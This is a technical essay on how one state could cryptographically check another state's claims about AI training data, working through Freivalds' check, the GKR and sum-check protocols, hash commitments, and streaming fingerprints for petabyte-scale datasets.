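# Checking AI training on data too large or too secret for the verifier to read: where unconditional soundness stops

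## The claim to be checked and the two kinds of guarantee

Verifying AI training means checking a developer's claim about which data it used, which procedure it ran, and which model resulted. A customer, a regulator or a foreign government may want this check. Suppose states A and B have agreed to keep instructions for making pathogens out of the training data of their largest models. State A announces that it trained a model with a stated procedure on a dataset D, and that D meets the rule. State B must check the announcement without a copy of D, because A does not want to hand it over. Even if A shared D, B might need days of machine time just to read it.

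*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, argues that rival states may refuse to limit their AI development when they cannot trust others to do the same. It covers verification methods that could work against a state determined to hide violations and would also protect models, data and code from theft. According to the paper, whatever the rule, much of the work is identifying which models, data and code a developer used, so that inspectors can test them. Cryptographic protocols can do part of that work, but the strength of their guarantee depends on what the verifier may do with the data.

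### Proofs and arguments

State A is the prover, which makes the claim and supplies the evidence. State B is the verifier, which asks the questions and decides whether to accept. A protocol between them should be complete, meaning that B accepts when A's claim is true and A follows the rules. It should also be sound, meaning that B almost never accepts a false claim. The soundness error is the probability that B accepts a false claim.

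Write ε for the soundness error. A protocol has statistical soundness, also called unconditional soundness, if for every false claim and every strategy of the prover

Pr[the verifier accepts] ≤ ε.

"Every strategy" includes strategies that need more computing power than exists on Earth. Computational soundness gives the same bound only against provers who cannot solve some problem that cryptographers believe is hard. A protocol with statistical soundness is called a proof, and one with only computational soundness is called an argument.

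A small proof shows where the unconditional guarantee comes from. Like most protocols in this area, it works in a finite field, a finite set of numbers with addition, multiplication and division. In the integers modulo 7, for example, 3 × 5 = 15 leaves remainder 1, so dividing by 3 is the same as multiplying by 5. Matrix multiplication makes up most of the arithmetic in training a language model, so suppose A claims that C is the product of two n × n matrices X and Y over the integers modulo a prime p. Recomputing the product by the schoolbook method takes about n³ multiplications. Rūsiņš Freivalds found a faster check in the 1970s. After A has sent C, B draws a vector r of n random field elements, computes X(Yr) and Cr, and accepts if they agree. This takes about 3n² multiplications.

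If C is wrong, the matrix E = C − XY has a nonzero entry, say in row i and column j. The check can pass only if row i of E multiplied by r gives zero. Whatever the other entries of r are, exactly one of the p possible values of r_j makes this product zero, so the soundness error is at most 1/p. For p = 2⁶¹ − 1, that is less than one in 10¹⁸. This bound holds however much computing power A has, because A had to send C before B drew r.

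However, B did need X and Y, so if X holds training data, B still needs that data. The same problem arises on a larger scale in the GKR protocol of Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum (2017), which handles long computations and makes no assumption about a dishonest prover's power. *Delegating Computation* states the protocol's main theorem with a soundness error of 1/2, which forty independent runs reduce to 2⁻⁴⁰, below one in a trillion.

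Arguments let the verifier avoid reading the data by using a hash function, a fixed procedure that turns an input of any length into a short string. SHA-256, for instance, returns 256 bits whether the input is a single word or a petabyte. The short string that stands for a large dataset is called its digest. Developers already use digests this way. *Think Twice* (2026), the technical report on the Metis-1.6 models, identifies their sealed training data, 806 files with about 805 billion tokens, by a SHA-256 hash that begins 65ef27f6. A verifier would need to check all 256 bits, because those eight characters carry only 32. An ordinary computer could match them in about four billion attempts by varying the last few bytes of a forged dataset.

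A commitment is a message that fixes data before the sender reveals it, and it is binding if the sender cannot later reveal different data that matches it. For example, State A might give B the digest of D in January. If B gains the right to inspect D in June, B hashes the data A produces and compares the result with the January digest.

There are 2^(8 × 10¹⁵) possible datasets of one petabyte and only 2²⁵⁶ possible digests, so enormous numbers of datasets share each digest. A prover with unlimited computing power could find two datasets with the same digest, one acceptable and one not, commit to that digest, and later show B either dataset. The same is true of any short commitment, however it is constructed. A protocol that uses a short commitment in place of D is therefore an argument, even if every other step is a proof.

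### When the prover is a state

A company that outsources a calculation to a cloud provider can treat the difference between a proof and an argument as a technicality, but a state checking another state's claim has less reason to, because it does not know what its opponent can compute.

Raw computing power is the smallest worry. The standard generic attack on a 256-bit hash function needs about 2¹²⁸ evaluations to find a collision, which would take a machine performing 10²¹ evaluations a second about ten billion years. Unpublished mathematics is harder to rule out. IBM's cipher designers knew by 1974 of a powerful method, differential cryptanalysis, and kept it secret at the request of the US National Security Agency; academic researchers published it only around 1990. The Flame spyware, which came to light in 2012, carried a Microsoft certificate forged by exploiting collisions in MD5, an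 older hash function. Cryptographers already knew that MD5 was weak, but they had not seen this variant of the attack.

Quantum computers affect some assumptions far more than others. A large enough machine could use Peter Shor's 1994 algorithm to compute discrete logarithms quickly, and several popular commitment schemes would then no longer be binding. The known quantum attacks on hash functions bring much smaller gains. A state could have such a machine without announcing it, and a treaty might have to last for decades.

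People who want to keep all unproved assumptions out of a treaty can point to all of this, and to how hard such a failure would be to detect. Nobody has proved that collisions in SHA-256 are hard to find. If A had secretly found a way to produce them, its false opening would pass B's check just as a true one would, with no broken seal or missing log for B to notice. That discovery would undermine every commitment of the same type at once. Even a state that had made no such discovery could not prove this to a suspicious partner, which would weaken the mutual confidence that verification is meant to build.

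The opposite view compares the hash function with the rest of the inspection. Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification: security features inside AI chips, taps on the network between chips, sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. The chip features still face unsolved technical problems and come from suppliers whom states cannot trust. The value of whistleblowing depends on how many accomplices a violation needs and how loyal they are. Baker and colleagues expect that a state could probably circumvent the chips, taps and sensors until research on them has made substantial progress. SHA-256, which cryptanalysts have attacked in public for more than two decades, looks stronger than any of these layers, so on this view a state that wanted to cheat would sooner hide a data centre than try to break the hash.

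The second view seems better for a well-studied hash function, though shared failures are a concern. The six layers are supposed to be largely independent, so that a state that defeats one must still get past the other five. But secure chip start-up and tamper-evident logs would probably rely on the same few hash functions, and a secret break could weaken several layers at once. Proofs also have physical dependencies. If B can get a statistical guarantee only by placing a device beside A's data, the guarantee is no more reliable than the device's casing and custody. Newer assumptions, and those that a quantum computer would defeat, deserve less trust than SHA-256.

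### How large a training dataset is

Developers report text data in tokens, the words and word fragments that a model reads. Converting tokens to bytes requires the average token length, which depends on the language and on the tokenizer, the program that splits the text. *Motif 3* (2026), a technical report on another language model, compares several tokenizers on a sample of about 23 megabytes. DeepSeek-V4's tokenizer averages 4.73 bytes per token on English, 3.80 on computer code and 3.34 on Korean. The corpus described in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) has more than 32 trillion tokens, which would be about 107 terabytes if all the text were Korean and 151 if it were all English. Storing 32 trillion tokens as numbers instead of text takes 68 terabytes, because 17 bits are enough to identify any entry in that tokenizer's vocabulary of about 129,000.

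Token counts mislead in other ways. Motif 3's 12.5 trillion tokens would be more than 15 trillion under any other tokenizer in the comparison. The model in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) trained on 23.8 trillion tokens, but only 13.7 trillion were distinct. It went through its code 2.3 times on average and through only part of its multilingual web text. The files released with *K2-Horizon* (2026) total 21.6 terabytes for a corpus of 22 trillion tokens. That is less than one byte per token, so the files must be compressed or hold fewer distinct tokens than the models trained on. An agreement should therefore define D as an exact string of bytes and list the order and repetitions as part of the training procedure.

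Raw web pages take up much more space than the text that survives filtering. Common Crawl, an organisation that regularly publishes copies of part of the web, measures its archives in tebibytes (TiB), each about 1.1 terabytes. *August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026) lists 360 TiB of uncompressed content, *June 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026) lists 354.59 TiB, and *May 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026) lists 365.56 TiB. Together the three crawls exceed one petabyte, though many pages recur from one crawl to the next. The text extracted from the August crawl takes up 5.84 TiB when compressed. Whether B has to deal with terabytes or petabytes can therefore depend on whether the claim covers only the finished training set or also the filtering that produced it.

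Video datasets commonly reach petabytes. *LAION-BVD* (Hochlehnert, Nezhurina and colleagues, 2026) describes an open collection of 80 million videos with a total running time of 13.5 million hours and a median resolution of 720p. At an assumed one megabit per second, which is modest for that resolution, the collection would take up about 6 petabytes. *Training Video Foundation Models with NVIDIA NeMo* (NVIDIA, 2025) presents software to cut up, caption and filter more than 100 petabytes of video, and *World Simulation with Video Foundation Models for Physical AI* (2025) reports the processing of over 200 million raw videos for a single family of models. General-purpose models also train on video. The smaller model in *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) trained on 26 trillion tokens of text and then on 22 trillion more tokens in a stage that added images, video and audio, so the size of the second stage's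 data can't be estimated from the number of bytes per text token.

| Dataset | Size as its makers give it | Size in bytes |
|---|---|---|
| *Think Twice* | 0.8 trillion tokens | 3 to 4 TB |
| *Motif 3* | 12.5 trillion tokens | 44 to 71 TB |
| *Beam Model Technical Report* | 13.7 trillion distinct tokens | 46 to 65 TB |
| *DeepSeek-V4* | over 32 trillion tokens | 107 to 151 TB |
| Common Crawl, August 2026 | 360 TiB | 396 TB |
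| Hochlehnert and colleagues | 13.5 million hours of video | about 6,000 TB at 1 Mbit/s |

The token rows use each tokenizer's lowest and highest averages where *Motif 3* lists them, and DeepSeek-V4's range for natural languages and code otherwise.

Let D be one petabyte (10¹⁵ bytes, or 8 × 10¹⁵ bits). That is about seven to nine times the size of DeepSeek-V4's text corpus, and a fraction of the size of a large video collection.

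### Time, space and permission

"The dataset is too large to check" can mean three different things, and a remedy for one may do nothing for the others.

Reading a petabyte in a single stream takes 11.6 days at one gigabyte per second and 28 hours at ten. A thousand machines that each read one terabyte at one gigabyte per second finish in 17 minutes. State A's machines have to read the training data to train on it, so A probably has enough bandwidth on its premises for another pass, but the connection between A and B may be far slower.

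Storing the data is a separate problem from reading it. A government could easily afford the fifty 20-terabyte drives needed to hold a petabyte, but that much data may not fit where the computing happens. NVIDIA says that a typical video training set takes up around 100 terabytes even after a tokenizer has compressed it, and that storing this much is infeasible on most computing clusters. Its software instead fetches the data from cloud storage during training. A verifier can similarly read the data in pieces and discard each one after processing it. In the protocol of Goldwasser and colleagues, the verifier's running time grows roughly in proportion to the length of the input, but its working memory grows only with the logarithm of the size of the computation. B may therefore need a day to read D, but doesn't need to store it.

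Buying more hardware does not give B permission to read the data. *K2-Horizon* notes that developers seldom publish their training data even when they publish the finished model, and some of the 200 million videos mentioned above came from proprietary collections. A state's D may include classified material, personal records, or a selection of data that took years to assemble and that a rival would like to copy. Permission can also be partial. A might let a sealed device read every byte inside A's own building, provided that only a few numbers leave the room. It might let B's inspectors read several thousand passages of their choosing, or it might release only a digest.

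Anyone designing a check for state B can start by writing the claim about training as a computation over a finite field and letting an interactive proof reduce it to a single question about D. The next step depends on how much of D B may read. If a device that B trusts may read all of D once, and B can keep its random numbers secret from A, B can answer the question itself and keep the statistical guarantee. If B may read only part of D, it has to work out which false claims a sample would expose. If B may read nothing, it has to accept a commitment and choose between the hardness assumption behind a hash function and the one behind a scheme whose commitments let A answer the question directly. B must then find out whether it is practical for A to produce a cryptographic argument for an entire training run. Finally, B needs non-mathematical evidence that the data behind the digest is the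 data on which A's chips actually trained.

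## Running the GKR protocol down to its last question

The GKR protocol lets State B check a long computation without repeating it. A and B first agree on an arithmetic circuit, a network of gates that each add or multiply two numbers in a finite field. The circuit's inputs are the data, and its outputs are the results A claims. The gates are arranged in layers, and each takes its two numbers from the layer below. The circuit's size S is the number of gates, and its depth d is the number of layers above the data.

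MIT's *GKR Protocol* (2026), a set of lecture notes, begins with a simple check that rarely catches a dishonest A. B asks A for the two values that went into the output gate and confirms that they give the claimed output. If the output is false, at least one of the two values must be false too. B picks one of them at random, asks what went into that gate, and carries on down to an input, which it can look up. A can arrange to have only one false value at each layer, so B catches it only by picking the false value every time. With d layers, the probability of that is 1/2ᵈ, or about one in a million for 20 layers.

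GKR also works down through the circuit, but B asks about an encoding of a whole layer instead of about a single gate. One wrong value anywhere in the layer changes the encoding almost everywhere, so B no longer has to guess where the error is.

### Encoding the data as a polynomial

Suppose the data consist of n = 2ᵐ field elements. Label each element with a string b of m bits, and write f(b) for its value. The multilinear extension of the data is

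f̃(z₁, …, z_m) = Σ_b f(b) · ∏_j [b_j z_j + (1 − b_j)(1 − z_j)],

where the sum runs over all 2ᵐ labels and the product over the m positions in a label. If z is itself a label, the product equals 1 for b = z and 0 for every other b, so f̃ returns the original value. The formula also gives a value at every other point of the field. No variable appears with a power above one, and Kalai (2025), in *The GKR Protocol*, proves by induction on m that no other polynomial of this kind agrees with the data on all the labels.

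Take the four values 3, 5, 2 and 7, with labels 00, 01, 10 and 11, and work in the integers modulo 97. Then

f̃(z₁, z₂) = 3(1 − z₁)(1 − z₂) + 5(1 − z₁)z₂ + 2z₁(1 − z₂) + 7z₁z₂ = 3 − z₁ + 2z₂ + 3z₁z₂.

At the point (4, 10), this gives 3 − 4 + 20 + 120 = 139, which leaves remainder 42. If the last data value were 8 instead of 7, the polynomial would increase by z₁z₂. Its value would then change at the 9,216 of the 9,409 points where neither coordinate is zero.

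The Schwartz–Zippel lemma says that this holds in general. Let g be a nonzero polynomial whose total degree, the largest sum of exponents in any term, is at most D. If r is a uniformly random point, then

Pr[g(r) = 0] ≤ D/|F|,

where |F| is the number of elements in the field. For one variable this is the familiar fact that a nonzero polynomial of degree D has at most D roots. For more variables, write g as a sum of powers of the first variable, with polynomials in the remaining variables as coefficients. Let k be the highest power whose coefficient is nonzero. That coefficient has degree at most D − k, so by induction it vanishes at the random point with probability at most (D − k)/|F|. If it doesn't vanish, what remains is a polynomial of degree k in the first variable, which is zero with probability at most k/|F|. The two probabilities add up to D/|F|.

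Two different datasets have different extensions, and their difference has total degree at most m. A petabyte stored with one byte per field element has about 10¹⁵ elements, so m = 50 variables are enough. With p = 2⁶¹ − 1, the extensions of two different petabyte datasets agree at a random point with probability at most 50/p, or about 2 in 10¹⁷.

### Checking a sum one variable at a time

B moves from layer to layer with the sum-check protocol, designed by Lund, Fortnow, Karloff and Nisan. The protocol checks a claim that Σ_b g(b) = v, where g is a polynomial with degree at most k in each of its m variables and b runs over all 2ᵐ m-bit strings.

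In the first round, A leaves the first variable free, sums g over all settings of the others, and sends B the resulting polynomial g₁(X). It has degree at most k, so k + 1 numbers describe it. B checks that g₁(0) + g₁(1) = v, then sends A a random field element r₁, called a challenge. The claim is now that, with the first variable fixed at r₁, the sum over the remaining variables is g₁(r₁). In the next round A frees the second variable, and so on. After m rounds every variable is fixed, and B has to check by some other means that g has the claimed value at the random point (r₁, …, r_m).

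The four data values above add to 17, so A might claim that f̃ sums to 17 over the four labels. A sends g₁(X) = 8 + X, and B checks that 8 + 9 = 17. If B draws 4, the claimed sum becomes g₁(4) = 12. A then sends g₂(X) = f̃(4, X) = 14X − 1, and B checks that −1 + 13 = 12. If B next draws 10, the remaining claim is f̃(4, 10) = 139, or 42 modulo 97, which matches the value computed above.

If A's claimed sum is false, A cannot send the true polynomial in that round, because its values at 0 and 1 would add up to the true sum. A has to send a different polynomial, and two different polynomials of degree k agree at no more than k points. A's false claim therefore turns into a true one with probability at most k/|F| in each round, and at most mk/|F| over m rounds. This bound holds however much computing power A has, but only if A sends each polynomial before it learns the challenge. *Agree on the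 Model, Verify the Inference* (2026), which applies GKR to running a trained language model, lists unpredictable challenges as a condition of soundness.

### From the outputs to the data

Number the layers from 0 at the output to d at the data. Write W_i for the values in layer i, W̃_i for their multilinear extension, and s_i for the number of bits in a gate's label. Thaler (2017), in *The GKR Protocol and Its Efficient Implementation*, expresses each layer through the one below it:

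W̃_i(z) = Σ_{b,c} [ãdd_i(z, b, c) · (W̃_{i+1}(b) + W̃_{i+1}(c)) + m̃ult_i(z, b, c) · W̃_{i+1}(b) · W̃_{i+1}(c)].

The functions add_i and mult_i describe the wiring. For instance, add_i(a, b, c) is 1 if gate a adds the values of gates b and c, and 0 otherwise. The tildes again stand for multilinear extensions.

B first evaluates the extension of A's list of claimed outputs at a random point and asks A to show that W̃₀ has the same value there. The formula turns this into a claim about a sum, and sum-check reduces that to a claim about a single random point (b*, c*). B can compute the wiring terms at that point, but it also needs W̃₁(b*) and W̃₁(c*), so A supplies both.

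Checking the two values separately would double the number of claims at every layer, so A and B reduce them to one claim. A sends a polynomial q that gives the values of W̃₁ along the straight line through b* and c*. B checks that q matches the two values A supplied, draws a random point on the line, and keeps only the claim about that point. They then repeat the process one layer further down. After d layers, the only claim left is that the multilinear extension of the input data has the value v at the random point r.

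A small circuit shows all the steps. It multiplies the first two of the four data values and the last two, then adds the products, still modulo 97. Layer 2 holds 3, 5, 2 and 7, layer 1 holds 15 and 14, and the output is 29. Since the wiring is so regular, shorter formulas will do. The output is W̃₁(0) + W̃₁(1), and

W̃₁(z) = Σ_g [zg + (1 − z)(1 − g)] · W̃₂(g, 0) · W̃₂(g, 1), with g equal to 0 or 1.

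Let h(X) = (9X − 4)(3 − X)(5 + 2X), which is the term inside this sum with z = 5 and g replaced by X. The table shows the protocol run with an honest prover and with one who claims that the output is 30. In both runs, B draws 5, 2 and 3.

| Step | Honest prover | Cheating prover |
|---|---|---|
| Claimed output | 29 | 30 |
| A's polynomial for W̃₁(X) | 15 − X | 15 |
| B adds its values at 0 and 1 | 15 + 14 = 29 | 15 + 15 = 30 |
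| B draws 5: claim about W̃₁(5) | 10 | 15 |
| A's polynomial for the sum | h(X) | h(X) + 5X |
| B adds its values at 0 and 1 | −60 + 70 = 10 | −60 + 75 = 15 |
| B draws 2: value of the polynomial | 29 | 39 |
| A's values for W̃₂(2, 0) and W̃₂(2, 1) | 1 and 9 | 1 and 79 |
| B multiplies them by 9 × 2 − 4 = 14 | 29 | 39 |
| B draws 3: final claim about W̃₂(2, 3) | 25 | 41 |
| B's own value from the data | 25 | 25 |

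The cheating prover passes every check that B can make from the messages. B catches it only in the last row, by computing 3 − 2 + 6 + 18 = 25 from the data. If B had drawn 0 at any of the three steps, the cheater would have escaped. Other false polynomials could let it escape on up to three challenges in the second step, so its overall chance of escaping is at most (1 + 3 + 1)/97, or about 5%. In the field with 2⁶¹ − 1 elements, that chance falls to about 2 in 10¹⁸.

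The same count works for any circuit. A layer whose inputs have s-bit labels needs 2s rounds of sum-check with polynomials of degree two, which contribute at most 4s/|F| to the soundness error. The polynomial q has degree at most s and contributes at most s/|F|. With s₀/|F| for the comparison of the outputs, the total is

ε ≤ (s₀ + 5(s₁ + s₂ + … + s_d)) / |F|.

*Soundness of the GKR Protocol for Sparse-Merkle Updates, with a Machine-Checked Core* (Kim, 2026) proves a slightly smaller bound for a verifier that merges the two claims with a random weight instead of a line. For circuits that only add and multiply, Kim's formula has 4s + 1 in place of 5s. The proof assistant Isabelle has checked Kim's bound on the chain of layers. Kim also describes a library for another proof assistant, Lean, that covers soundness for the whole protocol with addition and multiplication gates. Few components of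 an inspection regime could be proven reliable to this standard.

The theorem establishes only that a certain circuit gives a certain output on a certain input, not that the circuit expresses the treaty's rule. Kim points out that if the designers leave out a check, the protocol will prove the weaker statement with certainty.

### Where the factor n comes from

Theorem 1.1 of Goldwasser and colleagues gives the costs for circuits that a program can print out using very little memory, a condition called log-space uniformity. For an input of length n, the prover's time is polynomial in S, and the two parties exchange d · polylog(S) bits. The verifier runs in time

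n · poly(d, log S),

and this falls to poly(d, log S) if the verifier has "oracle access" to the encoded input, meaning that it can ask for the encoding's value at a point and rely on the answer. (Their encoding labels the data with symbols from a larger set than {0, 1}, which gives a polynomial of higher degree. The multilinear extension is the case with two symbols.)

The two running times differ by the time B spends on the last row of the table. Before that row, B uses only A's messages, its own random numbers and the description of the wiring, not the data. Thaler gives the verifier's total time as O(n + d log S + t), where t is the time to evaluate the wiring functions, and attributes the n term to evaluating W̃_d at the final point. Goldwasser and colleagues call that evaluation the verifier's heaviest computation and note that it doesn't depend on the circuit. B therefore does the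 same amount of work on the data whether A's claim is about a simple count or an entire training run.

*Efficiently Batching Unambiguous Interactive Proofs* (Berger, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) describes GKR as a reduction. It starts from the claim that a circuit C gives the output b on the input x and ends with the claim that the encoding of x has the value v at the point j. A's answers determine v, but j depends only on B's random numbers, so B could choose those numbers in advance and compute the encoding's value at j during a single pass over the data, as long as A doesn't learn them early.

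### A training run as a circuit

Training fits this scheme awkwardly because each step starts from the weights the previous step produced. The circuit must therefore compute the steps one after another, so its depth grows with the number of steps.

Suppose a run takes a million steps, each of depth one thousand, so that d = 10⁹, and no layer has more than 2⁶⁰ gates. That leaves room for 10²⁷ operations in all and for the gates that copy unused data down to the step that needs it. One thousand layers per step is low if every gate has only two inputs, since adding ten thousand products alone takes 14 layers. Designers can reduce the count by treating a larger operation as one layer, as *Agree on the Model, Verify the Inference* does with each backbone layer of its language model.

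With s = 60, each layer contributes at most 300/|F| to the soundness error, and the whole circuit at most 3 × 10¹¹/|F|. In the field with 2⁶¹ − 1 elements, the circuit's bound is about one in eight million, which may be too high for a treaty. An error of 2⁻⁴⁰ requires a field of about 79 bits, and with p = 2¹²⁷ − 1 the error falls below one in 10²⁶. A doesn't have to train with such large numbers. Kim's circuits compute with 31-bit numbers, and the verifier draws its challenges from a larger field of about 2¹²⁴ elements that contains them.

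In its task for language-model agents, *Interactive Proofs as a Unified Framework for Evaluating and Leveraging Verifiable Proof* (2026) counts the prover's messages per layer as 2s sum-check polynomials and one message for the line. Here that makes 120 polynomials of three numbers each and one of 61 numbers, or 421 numbers per layer. At 16 bytes per number, A sends about 6.7 kilobytes per layer and 6.7 terabytes for the run, and B sends back 1.9 terabytes of challenges. The total is less than 1% of the petabyte that B has to read anyway.

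| Quantity | Reading D | Running GKR on the training circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Bytes | 1,000 TB | 8.6 TB |
| Time at 10 GB/s | 28 hours | 14 minutes |
| Field multiplications by B | at least 10¹⁵ | about 10¹² |
| Rounds of messages | none | 1.2 × 10¹¹ |

The estimate of B's multiplications allows a thousand per layer and assumes that B can evaluate the wiring functions quickly. Thaler reports that this is possible for most circuits with repeated structure, and a training run repeats the same step a million times.

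The number of rounds causes more trouble than the number of bytes. B can't send a challenge until it has received the preceding polynomial, so the 121 rounds for each of a billion layers must run one after another. If B's device stands next to A's machines and a round takes ten microseconds, the exchange lasts 14 days. At one millisecond per round, it lasts almost four years. A also has to work backwards through the run, since the protocol starts with the final weights, so it must either keep the intermediate values or recompute them.

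B can save time by cutting the run into pieces. Suppose A hands over the complete state of the model, say four terabytes, at a thousand points during training. The two parties can then check the thousand stretches in parallel, which reduces the four years to about a day and a half. But B then has to read four more petabytes, and A may be even less willing to show its weights than its data.

The usual way to avoid the rounds is to compute each challenge by hashing all the messages before it, a method called the Fiat–Shamir transformation. A can then write out the whole proof alone. But an A with unlimited computing power could try different first messages until the hash produced a challenge that let a false claim pass, so the transformation turns the proof into an argument. If B wants to keep the statistical guarantee, its device has to take part in every round.

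Other unconditional proofs don't depend on the computation's depth, but they don't help with training. *On Doubly-Efficient Interactive Proof Systems* (Goldreich, 2017) surveys a construction by Reingold, Rothblum and Rothblum in which the amount of work depends on how much memory the computation uses. That memory must be below the square root of the input length. For a petabyte of input, the limit is about 11 megabytes, while a large model's weights take up terabytes. In 2025, after nearly ten years without progress on the problem, Berger and colleagues extended the method to longer computations, but their verifier's time still grows with the memory used.

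Checking the data against a rule takes far fewer layers than checking the training. A circuit that examines each document separately can examine them all in parallel, then combine the results in about 50 more layers. Assuming a depth of ten thousand, A's messages would total 67 megabytes, and the conversation would take 20 minutes at a millisecond per round. B could reasonably ask for a proof that D meets the rule even if a proof of the whole training run were infeasible. With either proof, B would still have to settle the final claim about D.

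### Why B cannot skip the data

If B starts with no information about D, no protocol can let it avoid reading D. The parity of a string of bits shows this. It is 0 if the string has an even number of ones and 1 if the number is odd, so flipping any single bit changes the parity.

Suppose A claims that D has parity 0. B may exchange any messages with A and read any bits of D, choosing them as it goes. Let x be a dataset of n bits with parity 0, and let q be the number of bits B reads on average when D = x and A is honest. The probabilities of reading each of the n bits add up to q, so there is some bit i that B reads with probability at most q/n. Let x′ be x with bit i flipped, so that x′ has parity 1.

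Now let the real data be x′, and let A behave exactly as an honest prover would if the data were x. As long as B doesn't read bit i, everything it sees is the same as in the honest run on x, and in that run it accepts. Therefore

Pr[B accepts the false claim] ≥ 1 − q/n.

To keep the soundness error at ε, B must read at least (1 − ε)n bits on average. That is half of the petabyte for an error of one half, and all but about 7,300 of its 8 × 10¹⁵ bits for an error of 2⁻⁴⁰.

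Parity is an extreme case because changing any one bit changes the result. The verifier may need to read much less to check a claim that tolerates a small amount of bad data. But the rule in the treaty between A and B is closer to parity, because a single document with instructions for making a pathogen makes the claim false, and A can put that document anywhere in the data.

This cheater runs the honest prover's program on slightly different data, so it needs no more computing power than the honest prover and doesn't have to break any code. Limiting A's computing power therefore doesn't help B here, and neither does assuming that some problem is hard. Argument systems are subject to the same limit. Goldwasser and colleagues note that in Joe Kilian's argument system, which relies on a hash function, the verifier's time is still linear in the length of the input.

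The cheat works because B starts with the same information whether the data are x or x′. It fails if B already holds something that depends on the data, such as a number B computed on an earlier pass, or a digest. If B holds the digest of x′, an A that answers as though the data were x must convince B that x has that digest. That requires a collision in the hash function, so an assumption about A's computing power now helps B.

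If B has never read D, though, the digest must have come from A. The protocol doesn't stop A from sending the digest of x, proving true statements about x, and training its model on x′. All the checks correctly pass, because A is now proving a claim about the data behind the digest rather than the data its chips trained on. B needs other evidence that the two are the same.

The new claim also needs careful wording. "Some dataset with this digest meets the rule" is almost uninformative, because so many datasets share each digest that one with almost any property is likely to exist. Kim makes the same point about hash trees, where almost every root has a valid path for almost any piece of data. The usual remedy is a stronger requirement called knowledge soundness, under which a prover who convinces B must possess suitable data, in the sense that an algorithm with access to the prover could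 extract it.

Once A has committed to its data, it can answer the last question of the GKR protocol. *FairZK* (2025), a system for proving that a machine-learning model is fair, has the prover commit to the input's multilinear extension before the protocol begins. At the end, the prover sends the extension's value at the random point, with a short proof that the value agrees with the commitment. The verifier checks the proof without seeing the input. In the example above, the cheater would have to prove that its committed polynomial equals 41 at (2, 3). If it had committed to 3, 5, 2 and 7, it could do so only by breaking the commitment scheme.

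## Reading all the data once and keeping a secret fingerprint

If a device that B trusts may read D from beginning to end, B can do the GKR protocol's final check itself, without storing D and without a commitment from A. *Verifying Computations with Streaming Interactive Proofs* (Cormode, Thaler and Yi, 2011) gives the method. Before the data arrives, B draws the random point r at which it will need the value of D's multilinear extension. As the data streams in, B adds each item's contribution to a running sum and discards the item. At the end, B holds the coordinates of r and a single field element, the secret fingerprint of D. When A later runs the protocol, B sends challenges that it drew in advance, so that A's final claim is about the value at r. B then compares the claimed value with the fingerprint.

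### The running sum

In the formula for the multilinear extension, the item with label b has the weight

χ_b(r) = ∏_j [b_j r_j + (1 − b_j)(1 − r_j)].

This weight depends on the label and on r, but not on the data. B therefore sets F = 0 and, whenever a value δ arrives with label b, updates

F ← F + δ · χ_b(r).

With the data 3, 5, 2 and 7 from the earlier example and r = (2, 3), the pass looks like this.

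| Item | Label | Weight | Contribution | Running sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 00 | 2 | 6 | 6 |
| 5 | 01 | −3 | −15 | −9 |
| 2 | 10 | −4 | −8 | −17 |
| 7 | 11 | 6 | 42 | 25 |

This is the 25 that exposed the cheating prover, whose final claim was 41. B could have computed it weeks before A claimed anything.

The items can arrive in any order, and a negative δ removes something that B counted earlier. Several devices that share r can each read part of D and add their sums at the end, which helps if A keeps its data on thousands of machines.

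As Cormode, Thaler and Yi note, r doesn't depend on the circuit either, so B can read D first and decide later what to ask. A device that reads everything can apply a simple rule fixed in advance, such as a search for a list of phrases, without A's help. The fingerprint is useful when B chooses the rule after reading D, or when the rule takes a lot of computation, such as running a large classifier on every document, or a lot of memory, such as searching for duplicates. In these cases, A does the computation and proves the result.

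Cormode, Thaler and Yi combine the running sum with GKR to prove that every problem in the class log-space uniform NC has a statistically sound protocol in which the verifier reads the data once. The verifier's memory and the total length of the messages are both polylogarithmic, meaning at most a fixed power of the logarithm of the number of possible labels. NC contains the problems that circuits of polynomial size and polylogarithmic depth can decide, or equivalently, those that a parallel computer with polynomially many processors can decide in polylogarithmic time. Examples include computing determinants and finding shortest paths in a graph.

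The shallow circuits that check D against a rule fit this class well, but a training run is too deep for it. The fingerprint still works for training because the verifier's memory needn't grow with the circuit's depth. *Practical Verified Computation with Streaming Interactive Proofs* (Cormode, Mitzenmacher and Thaler, 2011) gives a version of the GKR theorem with this property.

### One petabyte

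Cormode, Thaler and Yi tested a simpler protocol, which uses sum-check to prove the value of the sum of the squares of the items' frequencies in a stream. The verifier's pass over the data is the same as for GKR. On one core of a 64-bit AMD Opteron machine, in the field with p = 2⁶¹ − 1 elements, the verifier processed about 21 million updates a second. Its memory and the proof each stayed under one kilobyte, even for gigabytes of data, and checking the proof took less than a millisecond. The prover was about as fast as the verifier. The soundness error was at most 4 · 61/p, or about 10⁻¹⁶. The verifier rejected every proof that the researchers had altered or computed for a slightly different stream.

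Seven bytes fit into one element of this field. If the circuit needs each byte separately, B can store one byte per element, which takes seven times as many updates.

| For one petabyte | Seven bytes per element | One byte per element |
|---|---|---|
| Field elements | 1.4 × 10¹⁴ | 10¹⁵ |
| Coordinates of r | 48 | 50 |
| B's memory for r and the sum | 392 bytes | 408 bytes |
| Core-hours at the 2011 rate | 1,900 | 13,200 |
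| Transfer at 100 Gbit/s | 22 hours | 22 hours |
| Cores needed to keep up with the link | 85 | 600 |

The estimates for the 2011 processor are somewhat low, because an update takes time proportional to the number of coordinates and the test streams needed only about 32. The figure of 1,900 core-hours might be nearer 3,000. A proof of a whole training run needs a larger field, with p = 2¹²⁷ − 1, in which B would store about 750 bytes and each multiplication would take longer.

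Later work has reduced the number of multiplications. The 2011 method computes every weight from scratch, which takes dozens of them. *A Note on Efficient Computation of the Multilinear Extension* (Rothblum, 2024) derives each weight from the one before. If the labels follow a Gray code, an ordering in which neighbouring labels differ in one bit, each item takes one multiplication to update the weight and another to multiply the weight by the item. In ordinary counting order, the total is about three multiplications per item. Memory use is still proportional to the number of coordinates, and the work divides easily among cores. *Multilinear polynomials and multilinear extensions (MLEs)*, a web page of notes, reports a 2025 refinement that needs about one multiplication per item. These are operation counts, not measured speeds. If a current core performs an assumed billion field multiplications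 a second, three per item would take about 120 core-hours for the petabyte.

Any state can afford this. The hard parts are getting permission for B's device to read every byte of D and then keeping r secret from A.

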